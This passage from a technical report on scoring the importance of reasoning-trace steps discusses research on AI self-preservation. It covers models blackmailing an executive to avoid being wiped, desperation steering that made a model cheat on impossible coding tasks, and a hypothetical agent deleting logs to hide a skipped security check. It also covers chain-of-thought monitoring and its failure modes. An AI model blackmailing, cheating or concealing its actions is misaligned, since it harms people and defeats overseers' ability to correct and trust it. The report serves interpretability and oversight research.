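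Bogdan and colleagues also measured how each sentence changes the chance that a later one appears, which shows how backups arise. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, the model wrote a sentence adding up all the 4s and got 187. Writing that sentence made it 22 percentage points less likely to recheck the 4s in the hundreds place later. Another sentence, in which the model noted that a difference seemed large, made it 32 points more likely to go through its steps again. So the model may write a check only because a particular earlier sentence is missing or present, and deleting sentences from a finished trace can't reveal this.

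They compared these results with their sentence-masking method, which works on the finished text. The two sets of scores correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. Random variation in the rollouts explains some of the disagreement. The rest is consistent with the methods measuring different things, since resampling also captures indirect effects through newly written text.

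### When the idea comes back

The similarity filter checks only the first new sentence. If the model writes something else there and returns to the deleted idea three sentences later, the rollout still counts as lacking the idea. The model makes up for the missing sentence by writing it again, much as a network's later layers can make up for an ablated head.

Suppose that 90% of rollouts end in the original decision when a certain sentence is present. We replace the sentence and get these results:

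| Rollouts with a different first sentence | Number | Share with the original decision |
|---|---|---|
| The idea returns later | 80 | 90% |
| The idea never returns | 20 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 74% |

Counterfactual importance compares 90% with 74% and gives a score of 0.10. If we use only the 20 rollouts in which the idea never returns, we compare 90% with 10% and the score is 1.76. The more often an idea returns after being deleted, the more the first score understates its importance.

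In *Thought Branches*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues address this with two measures. The first, resilience, counts how many times they have to intervene before an idea stays away. They resample from the sentence and look for the new sentence most similar to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold τ, they add 1 to the count, move to that sentence and resample from there. They stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds. In symbols,

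resilience(*rᵢ*) = number of rounds in which max over *j* of sim(*rᵢ*, *tⱼ*) > τ,

where *tⱼ* are the sentences written in that round.

The second measure uses only rollouts that are free of the idea from the cut onwards:

restricted importance(*rᵢ*) = D( p(outcome | *tⱼ* differs from *rᵢ* for all *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ p(outcome | *rᵢ*) ).

Macar and colleagues call this "counterfactual++ importance". It differs from counterfactual importance only in that it applies the filter to every later sentence, not just the first.

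### The blackmail traces

They applied both measures to a scenario that researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a consulting firm's emails. It is 4:53 p.m., and the firm will wipe Alex at 5:00. Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, is the only person who can stop the wipe, and other emails reveal that he is having an affair. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers deliberately removed less harmful options and had not seen harmful behaviour of this kind in real use.

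Macar and colleagues used four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen-32B, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to accepting the wipe, and labelled each sentence by its function. These were the main labels:

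| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Only Kyle has the authority to stop this. |
| Self-preservation | My primary goal is survival. |
| Leverage identification | Kyle is having an affair. |
| Urgency | The wipe is less than 7 minutes away. |
| Plan generation | Threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. |
| Action execution | The text of the email to Kyle. |

Counterfactual importance was about the same for every type of sentence. Restricted importance differed by type; it was higher for plans and only about 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation. Self-preservation sentences also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences are more after-the-fact justifications than causes, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan.

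### Handwritten and resampled sentences

The same study tested whether researchers can learn what a sentence does by writing a replacement themselves, as many earlier studies had done. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, ethical concerns or suggestions to pause. They wrote some by hand and took others from other models' traces or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model write many next sentences at the chosen point and picked ones with the intended meaning.

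The first three kinds barely changed the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences changed it much more, and for some types of sentence they eliminated blackmail altogether. Results were similar in a second scenario, where the model could expose someone's private information by whistleblowing. Macar and colleagues also classified what happened in the text right after each insertion:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
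|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones did, but they had little effect on the final decision. The most likely explanation is that the model soon returned to its original plan, which a researcher would miss by checking only the next few words.

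Resampled sentences may also work better because they fit the situation. In one trace, the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have the passcode needed for the wipe. In the resampled sentence, it dismissed that idea with "However, that's speculative", and then turned to writing to the board about the risks of the wipe. A generic "Actually, I'm not sure about this" leaves unclear what is in doubt. Macar and colleagues had an agent compose sentences using the model's token probabilities, but these still worked less well than resampled ones, so making a sentence probable isn't enough.

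The advantage is less clear in mathematics. On competition problems, 32% of resampled sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9% of handwritten ones. This matters for earlier corruption tests, most of which used mathematics or exam questions. The blackmail results suggest that handwritten edits may understate the role of a trace in open-ended decisions, but they don't show the same for arithmetic.

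### Did self-preservation drive the blackmail?

The conference abstract of *Thought Branches* says that self-preservation sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". The paper's discussion more cautiously calls this a null finding and not definitive evidence about whether models act to preserve themselves. The cautious version is preferable for several reasons.

The restricted measure selects rollouts by what the model wrote after the cut, which can distort the comparison in either direction. The table in the numerical example above is consistent with two explanations. The 20 rollouts without the idea may have ended differently because the idea was missing, or the model may have started thinking about ethics, which made it both drop the idea and change its decision.

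Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose that talk of survival always raises the chance of blackmail by 20 percentage points. When the model goes straight to a plan, the rollout ends in blackmail 80% of the time with such talk and 60% without it. When the model deliberates for longer, those rates are 50% and 30%. If the model goes straight to a plan in a third of the rollouts with survival talk, their overall blackmail rate is 60%. If it does so in all the rollouts without survival talk, their rate is also 60%, and the measured importance is zero.

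Repeated resampling reduces this problem because it resamples from the point where the idea returned instead of discarding the whole rollout. It also helps that self-preservation sentences have low resilience, so the researchers had to intervene only a few times to remove them. The high scores for plans are more doubtful. A model can hardly blackmail Kyle without writing something like "threaten to expose the affair", so rollouts that never mention such a plan will rarely end in blackmail, whatever caused the decision.

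The low resilience depends in turn on the similarity threshold, which was again a median. "My primary goal is survival" and "I must stop the wipe at all costs" express much the same motive in different words. If their similarity falls below the threshold, the search counts the motive as gone even though the model has only rephrased it. Plans may look more persistent partly because they keep mentioning the same details, such as Kyle, the affair and the email. Checking the results at several thresholds, or having people judge whether the motive is still there, would help settle this.

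Even a perfect filter would apply only to text after the cut. Any earlier sentences about survival stay in place and can have the same effect as the one the researchers removed. Leave-one-out has the same weakness with backup steps. Other types of sentence can also express the motive. The example of a plan in the table above includes the demand that Kyle cancel the wipe, although the labelling instructions gave self-preservation precedence over other labels.

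The motive is also in the prompt, where the model reads that it is about to be wiped and is asked to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A sentence that repeats information from the prompt can score zero even when it states the real cause of a decision, as an experiment by Du and colleagues shows. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories whose writers most readers judged to be in the wrong, and sometimes added a cue suggesting the opposite. The cue clearly influenced the model, which gave the suggested answer 95% of the time with the cue and 37% of the time without it. Yet only 15% of the traces with the cue contained any step that changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 58% of those without it. Even steps that mentioned the cue usually had no effect, because the model had already read it in the prompt.

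Macar and colleagues also inserted extra self-preservation sentences into the traces. The rate of blackmail hardly changed, so one more such sentence does not tip the decision. But when the motive is already in the prompt, and perhaps in earlier sentences, inserting it again is like adding another copy of A to the baker's trace.

If blackmail is about as likely as not, a score of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a change of two to four percentage points. But two groups of 100 rollouts with exactly the same chance of blackmail would differ by luck, and their average score would be about 0.01. An average below that suggests either that the calculation pooled many sentences or that, for most of these sentences, nearly every rollout ended the same way with or without them. In the second case, the decision was already settled, and no sentence at that point could have scored highly. Bogdan and colleagues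 guarded against this in mathematics by choosing problems with uncertain outcomes and ignoring sentences after the model had settled on an answer. The blackmail traces, by contrast, had all ended in blackmail.

An influence can also be spread over so many sentences that none stands out. In another experiment from *Thought Branches*, R1-Distill-14B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The researchers took 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied longer and longer openings of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times from each opening. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the openings got longer. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model saw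 the hint. A wish to survive could influence a blackmail trace in the same way.

Finally, a motive may affect the decision without appearing in the text. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt different emotions, and used the stories to identify patterns of internal activity that correspond to those emotions. They then tested an early, unreleased version of the model on blackmail scenarios like the one with Alex, and it blackmailed someone 22% of the time. Strengthening the desperation pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the calm pattern lowered it. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, strengthening the desperation pattern made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

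These experiments show that an internal state can change a decision without producing a sentence that researchers could resample, though they used a different model, and desperation isn't the same as a wish to survive. In an unsteered blackmail run, the desperation pattern was strongest as the model reasoned about having only seven minutes left. *Thought Branches* would probably label that reasoning as urgency, not self-preservation.

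The evidence suggests only that, in these traces, writing one more sentence about survival made little difference to what the model did next. To test the motive itself, researchers would have to remove it everywhere at once. They could rewrite the prompt so that nothing threatens Alex, or start from an empty trace and resample every sentence that expresses the motive, however it is worded. Comparing both versions with the original would show how much the threat contributes and how much of that contribution depends on the model writing about it.

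### The cost of resampling

The rollouts that keep one sentence can also serve as the rollouts that drop the next, so a trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,500 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged about 4,200 tokens. If each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, scoring one trace means generating about 30 million tokens, and measuring resilience means generating even more. Leave-one-out with forced answers needs only 145 short answers for the same trace. Wei and colleagues cite the amount of computation as a disadvantage of resampling compared with AttriCoT. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to studying traces afterwards than to monitoring a model as it works.

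They also tried a design that required less computation, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters and averaged the effects within each cluster. Sentences restating that the question was only whether to interview the candidate made the model up to 7.5 percentage points more likely to agree. Although 99% of traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a refusal, that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. This approach estimates the effect of a kind of sentence, so it can't identify the turning point in a particular trace.

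Predicting the scores without any rollouts would save far more, but the text alone doesn't seem to be enough. In one of Du and colleagues' traces, the model twice writes that it may have made a mistake. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer doesn't change. The second time, it finds a sign error and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues trained language models to spot such consequential steps, which made up about 2% of the total, and measured their precision averaged over different levels of recall. On traces with wrong answers, the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30, around half the maximum of roughly 0.6 that random variation in the rollouts would allow. On traces with correct answers, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, although the maximum was 0.51 to 0.64.

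The model's activations may contain more information about which steps matter. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes trained on these activations can reliably identify the sentences rated important by resampling, using a tiny fraction of the compute that resampling needs. Nikankin and colleagues' probes instead predicted which steps a search could delete from a finished trace.

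The paper also takes the probes' success as evidence that resampling scores reflect the model's computation and are not an artefact of the method, but accuracy alone doesn't show this. Plans tend to score higher than calculations, and Bogdan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's type fairly well from activations. A probe could therefore do well by identifying plans, without detecting which plan changed the outcome. It could also learn a consistent flaw in the scores, such as a similarity filter that treats rephrased motives as new ideas. A better test would compare sentences of the same type at similar points in a trace and check whether the probe can still identify those that change what the model does.

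## How stable the scores are

A score is stable if it stays roughly the same when something changes that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, where one step ends and the next begins, the order of deletion, what replaces a deleted step, or which model reads the trace. If a score is unstable, a researcher might call a step unnecessary under one set-up and essential under another that is equally reasonable. A stable score can still be wrong. In the theatre trace, every leave-one-out score is 0 on every run, although the reader needs at least two of the steps to answer.

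Two methods can also each be stable and still disagree. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) makes this point about methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Four methods' rankings of individual training tasks had stability scores of 0.70 to 0.85 across different seeds and saved versions of the model. The paper notes that small changes in the estimates can reorder tasks that partly replace each other. Grouping the tasks by the process that generated them raised the scores slightly, to between 0.72 and 0.91. We expect something similar in the baker's trace, where a little noise could easily change whether A or B ranks higher but would hardly change their combined score.

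### Repeat runs

Scores vary between runs because models sample their answers and because researchers often sample which sets of steps to test. Du and colleagues criticise earlier work that scored each step from only eight rollouts. Suppose a model is right half the time and a step makes no difference. If we compare eight rollouts with the step and eight without it, the success rates will differ by at least 25 percentage points in 45% of cases. With 100 rollouts on each side, that happens in about 1 in 2,000 cases.

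Researchers repeat benchmark results more often than the rankings behind them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports results for three training seeds of a method that ranks the components of a model. Its main benchmark score averaged 2.03 over 12 combinations of task and model, with a standard deviation of only 0.038. One combination varied much more, scoring 2.99 with the first seed and averaging 2.50 over all three. But identical benchmark scores wouldn't show that the rankings were the same. If two components can substitute for each other, one run can rank the first highly and another the second, and both rankings will score equally well.

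### Where the cuts fall and what goes first

Li and colleagues split traces at blank lines, and acknowledge that splitting them by sentence or clause might change their entropy scores. They didn't test this, but they did find that low-entropy steps were safer to delete than low-entropy tokens. When they removed the lowest-entropy steps from R1-Distill-14B's traces, accuracy held until about 40% of the tokens were gone. When they removed the lowest-entropy tokens individually, accuracy had dropped sharply by the time 20% were gone. Their explanation is that a predictable word or operator can be indispensable to the sentence around it.

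Chowdhury and Manocha's comparison of sentences with paragraphs also measures how much text can be deleted. Neither result shows how often the same words are judged the same way. To measure that, a researcher would have to run the search once with sentences as steps and once with paragraphs, mark each word as kept or deleted, and count how often the two runs agree.

Checks on the order of deletion have the same gap. In Nikankin and colleagues' search, the order changes how many steps survive. They also varied how probable the shortened text had to be as a continuation of the question, and tried three ways of measuring one step's influence on another. The average number of surviving steps hardly changed, except that more steps stayed at the strictest probability threshold. But different steps can survive even when the number stays the same. {A, C} and {B, C} in the baker's trace are the same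 size and share only one of their three steps, and the two sets in the theatre trace share none. Reporting the overlap between the sets would take no extra model runs.

### What replaces the deleted text

Li and colleagues replaced low-entropy steps with a marker meaning "skip", a generic mask token, the words "and then", or nothing. With 80% of the steps removed, accuracy was 74% in all four cases. With 90% removed, it was 70% for the skip marker and "and then", and 68% for the mask token and plain removal. They conclude that signaling an omission is critical when removing so much. But they used 50 problems, so the difference of two percentage points is a single problem. The mask token also signals an omission, and it did no better than plain removal.

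The wording of a placeholder can matter far more than this. Garcia replaced the final answer in worked solutions with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of its answer on 94 of 100 problems, and its accuracy was 6%. Its accuracy was 27% when the placeholder was the more neutral "The calculation above gives the result." The same change raised the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, another small model, from 41% to 90%. A researcher who tried only the first placeholder might have blamed the missing answer for all the errors.

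Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared deletion with infilling, which replaces the removed words with words from other texts. They tested whether the words an explanation method marks as important preserve a model's prediction better than random words do. For each text, they kept the top 20% of tokens, deleted or replaced the rest, and repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The method's win rate is the share of random selections it beat.

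In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a method picks "gorgeous" and "seductive" from a film review, and its win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with infilling. The largest gap came from Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with infilling. On long film reviews, the same model had a higher win rate with infilling (92%) than with deletion (71%). Gaps this large were unusual. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and task, the choice between deletion and infilling moved the win rate across 55%, the threshold they use for positive evidence. These tests removed most of the words in a text, which leaves fragments. Deleting one sentence from a trace disrupts the language less, so the choice probably matters less there.

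Scores also depend on what happens to the later steps. *LIFT* describes two versions of a test in which a researcher alters a step and then either keeps all the later steps or has the model rewrite them. Scores are typically higher when the model rewrites them. When the later steps stay and the last one calculates the answer, altering an earlier step hardly changes the answer's probability.

### The final answer line

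Garcia measured how much one line can contribute to a corruption test's result. The worked solutions in GSM8K end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided each solution into thirds, corrupted every eligible step in one third, and asked Qwen 2.5-3B for the answer. The table shows the model's accuracy on 100 problems with the answer line and 300 without it.

| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
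|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

With the answer line in place, only the end of the solution seems to matter, probably because corrupting the end also changes the number in that line, which the model then copies. Without the line, corrupting the end causes a drop of 4 points instead of 76, and the middle matters slightly more.

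The first row shows that this model does almost as well without the line. The line therefore looks dispensable when we delete it, even though it looks decisive when we corrupt it, because deletion tests whether the model needs the line and corruption tests whether the model follows it when it is wrong.

Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
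|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Garcia takes these results as evidence that the answer line dominates. It does have the larger effect, but the reasoning also matters. For Qwen 2.5-3B, correcting the reasoning adds 5 points when the answer line is right and 38 points when the answer line is wrong. We would expect this if the two were partly redundant, and a test that always left a correct answer line in place would miss most of the reasoning's effect.

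The position of the line also matters. When Garcia put a wrong answer in a heading before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B gave that answer on 2% of problems, compared with 59% when the wrong answer was the last step. In a set of artificial problems whose solutions never state the answer, the beginning mattered more than the end. Corrupting the first third lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%.

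These results don't show that models ignore their reasoning as they write it. Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through its own solutions and made it answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three, and 56% after the whole solution, so it evidently needed the steps to reach the answer. But a corruption test on a finished solution may mainly detect where the answer appears. Garcia recommends corrupting every part of the trace in turn and repeating the test without the answer line.

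### Editing a step and patching its activations

A researcher can also change the model's activations, the internal values it computes for each token at each layer, without changing the text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares this approach with editing the text of the same steps.

Qwen3 models were given lists of facts about made-up names and had to follow a chain of two to six links, writing down the name they reached at each step. Each step was assigned an alternative name that would lead to a different, known final answer. An intervention counted as successful only if the model gave that answer. This is stricter than counting any change in the answer, because an intervention that merely disrupts the model's reasoning will rarely produce that particular one.

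In the text test, they replaced the name in the trace with the alternative, cut everything after it, and let the model continue. In the activation test, they first ran the model on a prompt with one changed fact, so that it wrote the alternative name itself, and saved the activations for that name. They then reran the original problem and, at one layer, swapped in the saved activations where the model had written the original name, leaving the visible text unchanged.

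For Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, and patching the activations at the eighth of 36 layers produced it in 76.9%. When the same activations were patched into a random position, the rate was 11.3%. Among matched items, 111 gave the predicted answer only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its written steps, but some of the gap between editing and patching may come from dependence that patching misses. A text edit removes the original name from the trace completely. A patch at layer 8 affects only later layers, so the tokens that follow can still pick up the original name in the first eight layers. Some alternative names also had a different number of tokens from the originals, so the patch covered them only partly. Even patching the relevant fact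 in the prompt, which the model needs, gave the predicted answer in only 83% of cases.

The gap was 20 points for chains of two links and 7 points for chains of six, so a constant weakness in patching wouldn't fully explain it. The result also depends on which layer is patched, and no single layer gives the true figure. The success rate was 78% at layer 4, but the effect had disappeared by layer 20, presumably because the relevant information had already passed to the later text at earlier layers.

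The ranking of the models was more stable than the percentages. Qwen3-1.7B scored lower than Qwen3-4B on both tests, at 67.6% for text editing and 54.8% for patching at its best middle layer. On chains of six links, patching succeeded in only 30% of its cases. Both tests support the claim that the larger model relied more on its written steps, at least on this artificial task.

### Which model reads the trace

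Any capable reader should give a similar result if a researcher wants to know what a text contains, but replacing the original model changes what the test measures if the researcher wants to know what that model relied on. Du and colleagues warn against assuming that a partial trace is as useful to a second model as to the one that wrote it, and Zhai and colleagues' results with an outside reader support the warning.

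Garcia's conflicting answers also affected some readers far more than others. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer on 63% of problems, Qwen 2.5-7B on 100%, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) on 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B on 1%. Garcia describes a steady decline with size, but the rate rises from 3B to 7B before falling, and the tests used different versions of the problems. The version matters, since Qwen 2.5-7B's rate was 59% in the test that moved the answer line and 100% in this one. Even so, a result from a small reader could be wrong for a large one.

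Nikankin and colleagues report high agreement between models about which steps are important. They passed one model's traces through a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations to predict which steps the search had kept. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the first model's activations, and the two usually made the same prediction for a step. But all of the labels came from deleting steps and testing the first model, so the result shows only that the second model's activations contain enough information to predict those labels. Testing whether the second model needs the same steps would require running the search again with the second model as the reader and comparing the surviving steps.

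### Deletion curves

Researchers usually evaluate a ranking of steps with a deletion curve, also called a perturbation curve. They remove the highest-ranked step, then the top two, then the top three, and plot the total fall in v after each removal. A good ranking should make v fall quickly, so they summarise the curve by the area under it. Wei and colleagues used this test to compare AttriCoT with competing methods.

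The test favours scores that are themselves computed by deleting steps. The first point on the curve is the fall in v after one deletion, and the step with the highest leave-one-out score produces the largest possible fall by definition. AttriCoT's scores are falls in log probability after single deletions, which is what the curve measures, while the sentence-masking method it beat uses a different quantity. AttriCoT can therefore lose at the first point only through sampling or fitting error, and this may explain some of its lead at later points. The curve shows that AttriCoT predicts the effects of deletion well, but not that deletion is the right measure of importance. A greedy ranking gets a similar advantage if the test deletes steps in the order that the search chose.

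Backups are also a problem for deletion curves. In the theatre trace, A and B, which make up the shorter count, have Shapley values of 3/10 each, while C, D and E have 2/15 each, so the Shapley ranking puts A and B first. The table compares this ranking with one that alternates between the counts. It also includes an insertion test, which starts from an empty trace and adds the highest-ranked steps first.

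| Ranking | Deletions until the reader fails | Additions until the reader succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 3 | 2 |
| A, C, B, D, E | 2 | 3 |

The alternating ranking scores better on the deletion test because it breaks both counts with two deletions, while the Shapley ranking scores better on the insertion test because it completes one count with two additions. Which ranking is better depends on whether the goal is to break the answer or preserve it.

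Comparing a ranking with random selections helps show whether its curve is meaningful, but redundancy affects this comparison too. Basu and Chakraborty judged 120 combinations of reasoning model, task and measure by both the raw comprehensiveness score (the loss when the chosen steps are deleted), with a threshold of 0.5, and a win rate of at least 55% against random selections. The verdicts differed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of these, only the raw score met its threshold. They conclude that the raw scores were high because removing almost any text did damage.

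That is a fair criticism of the raw score, but a low win rate doesn't show that the chosen steps were unimportant. Their published formula counts only strict wins, so a tie counts against the method. Suppose a method deletes A, C and D from the theatre trace, and the reader fails. Nine of the ten ways to delete three steps have the same result, so the method beats only 10% of them. Basu and Chakraborty's labels would class this as worse than random, although no other choice could have done more damage.

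### Retraining after deletion

Another objection to deletion curves is that a model may fail because it has never seen such damaged inputs, rather than because it needs the missing information. To address this, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test for image classifiers in 2019 called ROAR (remove and retrain). They removed the pixels that a method ranked as most important from both the training and test images, trained a new model on what was left, and measured how far accuracy fell. Several popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

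Retraining fixes one problem but makes the redundancy problem worse. If two parts of an image carry the same information and we remove one, the new model can learn to use the other. Accuracy then stays high even if the original model relied entirely on the part we removed. ROAR therefore measures how much information the remaining data contains, as do the studies that train new models on shortened traces.

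### Disagreement between methods

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared popular methods for explaining predictions, using measures such as how many top features two methods shared and whether they ranked them in the same order. The methods often disagreed. The team also interviewed data scientists, who often ran into these disagreements at work and had no principled way to resolve them.

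The scores in this report can disagree even when we calculate them exactly, as in the theatre trace:

| Step | Leave-one-out | Survives greedy deletion in a random order | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 60% of orders | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| C, D, E | 0 | 40% of orders | 1/2 | 2/15 |

None of these numbers is a mistake, so more careful measurement wouldn't bring the columns closer together.

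No published study seems to compare leave-one-out, greedy deletion, sufficiency and Shapley values on the same reasoning traces. The closest is Liu and colleagues' study of agents' instructions, which included Shapley values, leave-one-out, the success of each block alone, random removal, and the least core, another method from game theory. It did not include greedy deletion.

### Tests with known backups

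A better test would use texts in which the researcher already knows what information is redundant. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) does this for long documents with text and charts, where the same fact often appears in more than one place. It hides either the one place a benchmark lists as the fact's source or every place the fact appears. If a model answers correctly in the first case but not in the second, it needed the fact, but hiding one place did not reveal this.

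The paper also found that the way a benchmark is built can filter out redundancy. One benchmark was built by hiding each part of a page in turn, picking the part whose removal most disrupted the answer, and discarding ambiguous cases. This process kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once on the page but only 37% of those whose fact appeared more than once. The share of questions with repeated facts fell from 21% to 12%, so the benchmark under-represents the questions on which single deletions are least reliable. Nikankin and colleagues' filters may have a similar effect on traces, since they remove many of the backups before the search begins.

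The copies in these documents occurred naturally, and the researchers had to find them. Nobody seems to have published a test that deliberately adds copies to reasoning traces. Such a test could leave a necessary fact out of the question, so that the reader could learn it only from the trace, which would state it once, twice or ten times. Some copies could repeat the fact word for word, and others could derive it from different information. A researcher would then know which steps could replace each other, and could check how often each score distinguished them from irrelevant remarks of the same length.

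## What each score can tell an overseer

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes a monitor for written reasoning as an automated system that reads a model's trace and flags anything suspicious. Someone can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work. First, some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing down intermediate results. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, although training could weaken this habit, for example by penalising long traces. Both reasons can hold even if the trace is incomplete. But they warn that when a model doesn't need to write out its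 reasoning, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety, because the harmful reasoning could take place in the model's activations.

An overseer who has read a trace might want to make any of four claims:

1. This stated reason drove the action.
2. This troubling sentence played no part.
3. The model could not have done the task without its written reasoning.
4. We can cut this step before a reviewer reads the trace.

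Each claim needs different evidence, and a score that supports one of them can mislead an overseer about another.

### Two reasons for one action

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to tidy up a server, and the agent deletes a folder of logs. Its trace has four steps:

- **M:** These logs show that I skipped a security check, so it would be better if they were gone.
- **A:** The logs are 120 days old.
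- **P:** Company policy is to delete logs after 90 days.
- **F:** The folder is called "archive-2".

M is an illegitimate reason for deleting the logs, while A and P together make a legitimate one. We assume that when the agent rereads any part of this trace, it deletes the logs only if it finds at least one complete reason, and that one is always enough. The value v now records whether the agent still deletes the logs, so v(S) = 1 if S contains M or both A and P.

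| Step | Leave-one-out | Greedy, earliest tied step first | Greedy, latest tied step first | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | deleted | kept | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A | 0 | kept | deleted | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| P | 0 | kept | deleted | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| F | 0 | deleted | deleted | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out scores make the motive look as irrelevant as the folder's name. Greedy deletion leaves one complete reason, and which one depends on the tie-breaking rule. The earliest-first rule leaves two lines that show an agent following company policy.

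The Shapley value gives M four times as much credit as A or P because the legitimate reason takes two sentences, so an investigator shouldn't conclude from the scores that the motive was mostly to blame. If the agent had stated that reason in one sentence, M would score 1/2. If it had then repeated that sentence, M would score 1/3.

An investigator should therefore report what the agent did after each removal, as well as the score. The agent deletes the logs with or without M when the other steps are intact, and also when M is the only step left. It keeps the logs when we remove M and either A or P. Either reason was enough for the agent to delete the logs, so these tests can't show which one it acted on. The investigator should also quote M in full, because an agent that writes about hiding a skipped check is a concern even if company policy required it to delete the logs.

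Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, propose a format that suits such a report. Each claim comes with a "licensing statement" that names the property claimed and the text examined, and marks each link the claim relies on as supported, unsupported or assumed. These links run from the model's computation to its trace, its output and the monitor's verdict. In the logs case, the deletions support the link from the finished trace to the action. The link from the agent's computation to its trace is only assumed, so the claim that the agent wanted to hide its mistake is conditional at best.

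Li, Ma and colleagues also ask for a way to test each assumed link. In this case, an investigator could vary the facts in the prompt and run the agent many times from the start, with logs that are 30 or 120 days old and that do or don't show the skipped check. If the agent deletes 30-day-old logs only when they show the skipped check, the motive can drive the action without the policy. This would show how the agent tends to behave, but not what drove the original run. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model's answers vary by chance, so such experiments measure influence across many responses and can't determine whether a single response was influenced.

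### Did the stated reason drive the action?

This claim has two premises: the action depended on the reason, and the sentence reports a reason the model really had. A high leave-one-out score supports the first premise for the finished trace, and resampling supports it for a model that is still writing. Scores that reward sufficiency can mislead here. If the agent had added "So I'll delete the folder", that sentence would have the same Shapley value as M (5/12 each), although it only announces the decision.

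The second premise fails if the model wrote the reason after it had already settled on an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine models on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each step, they used the model's internal state to estimate how strongly it favoured the correct answer, and checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58% were steps where the internal signal hardly changed while the model kept writing out reasoning.

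Two interventions suggest that the models didn't need much of this later text. Replacing such steps with other text left accuracy essentially unchanged, and cutting the trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. The second result is weaker evidence, because a random cut may fall before the model has settled on an answer, which would lower accuracy even if the later steps were useful.

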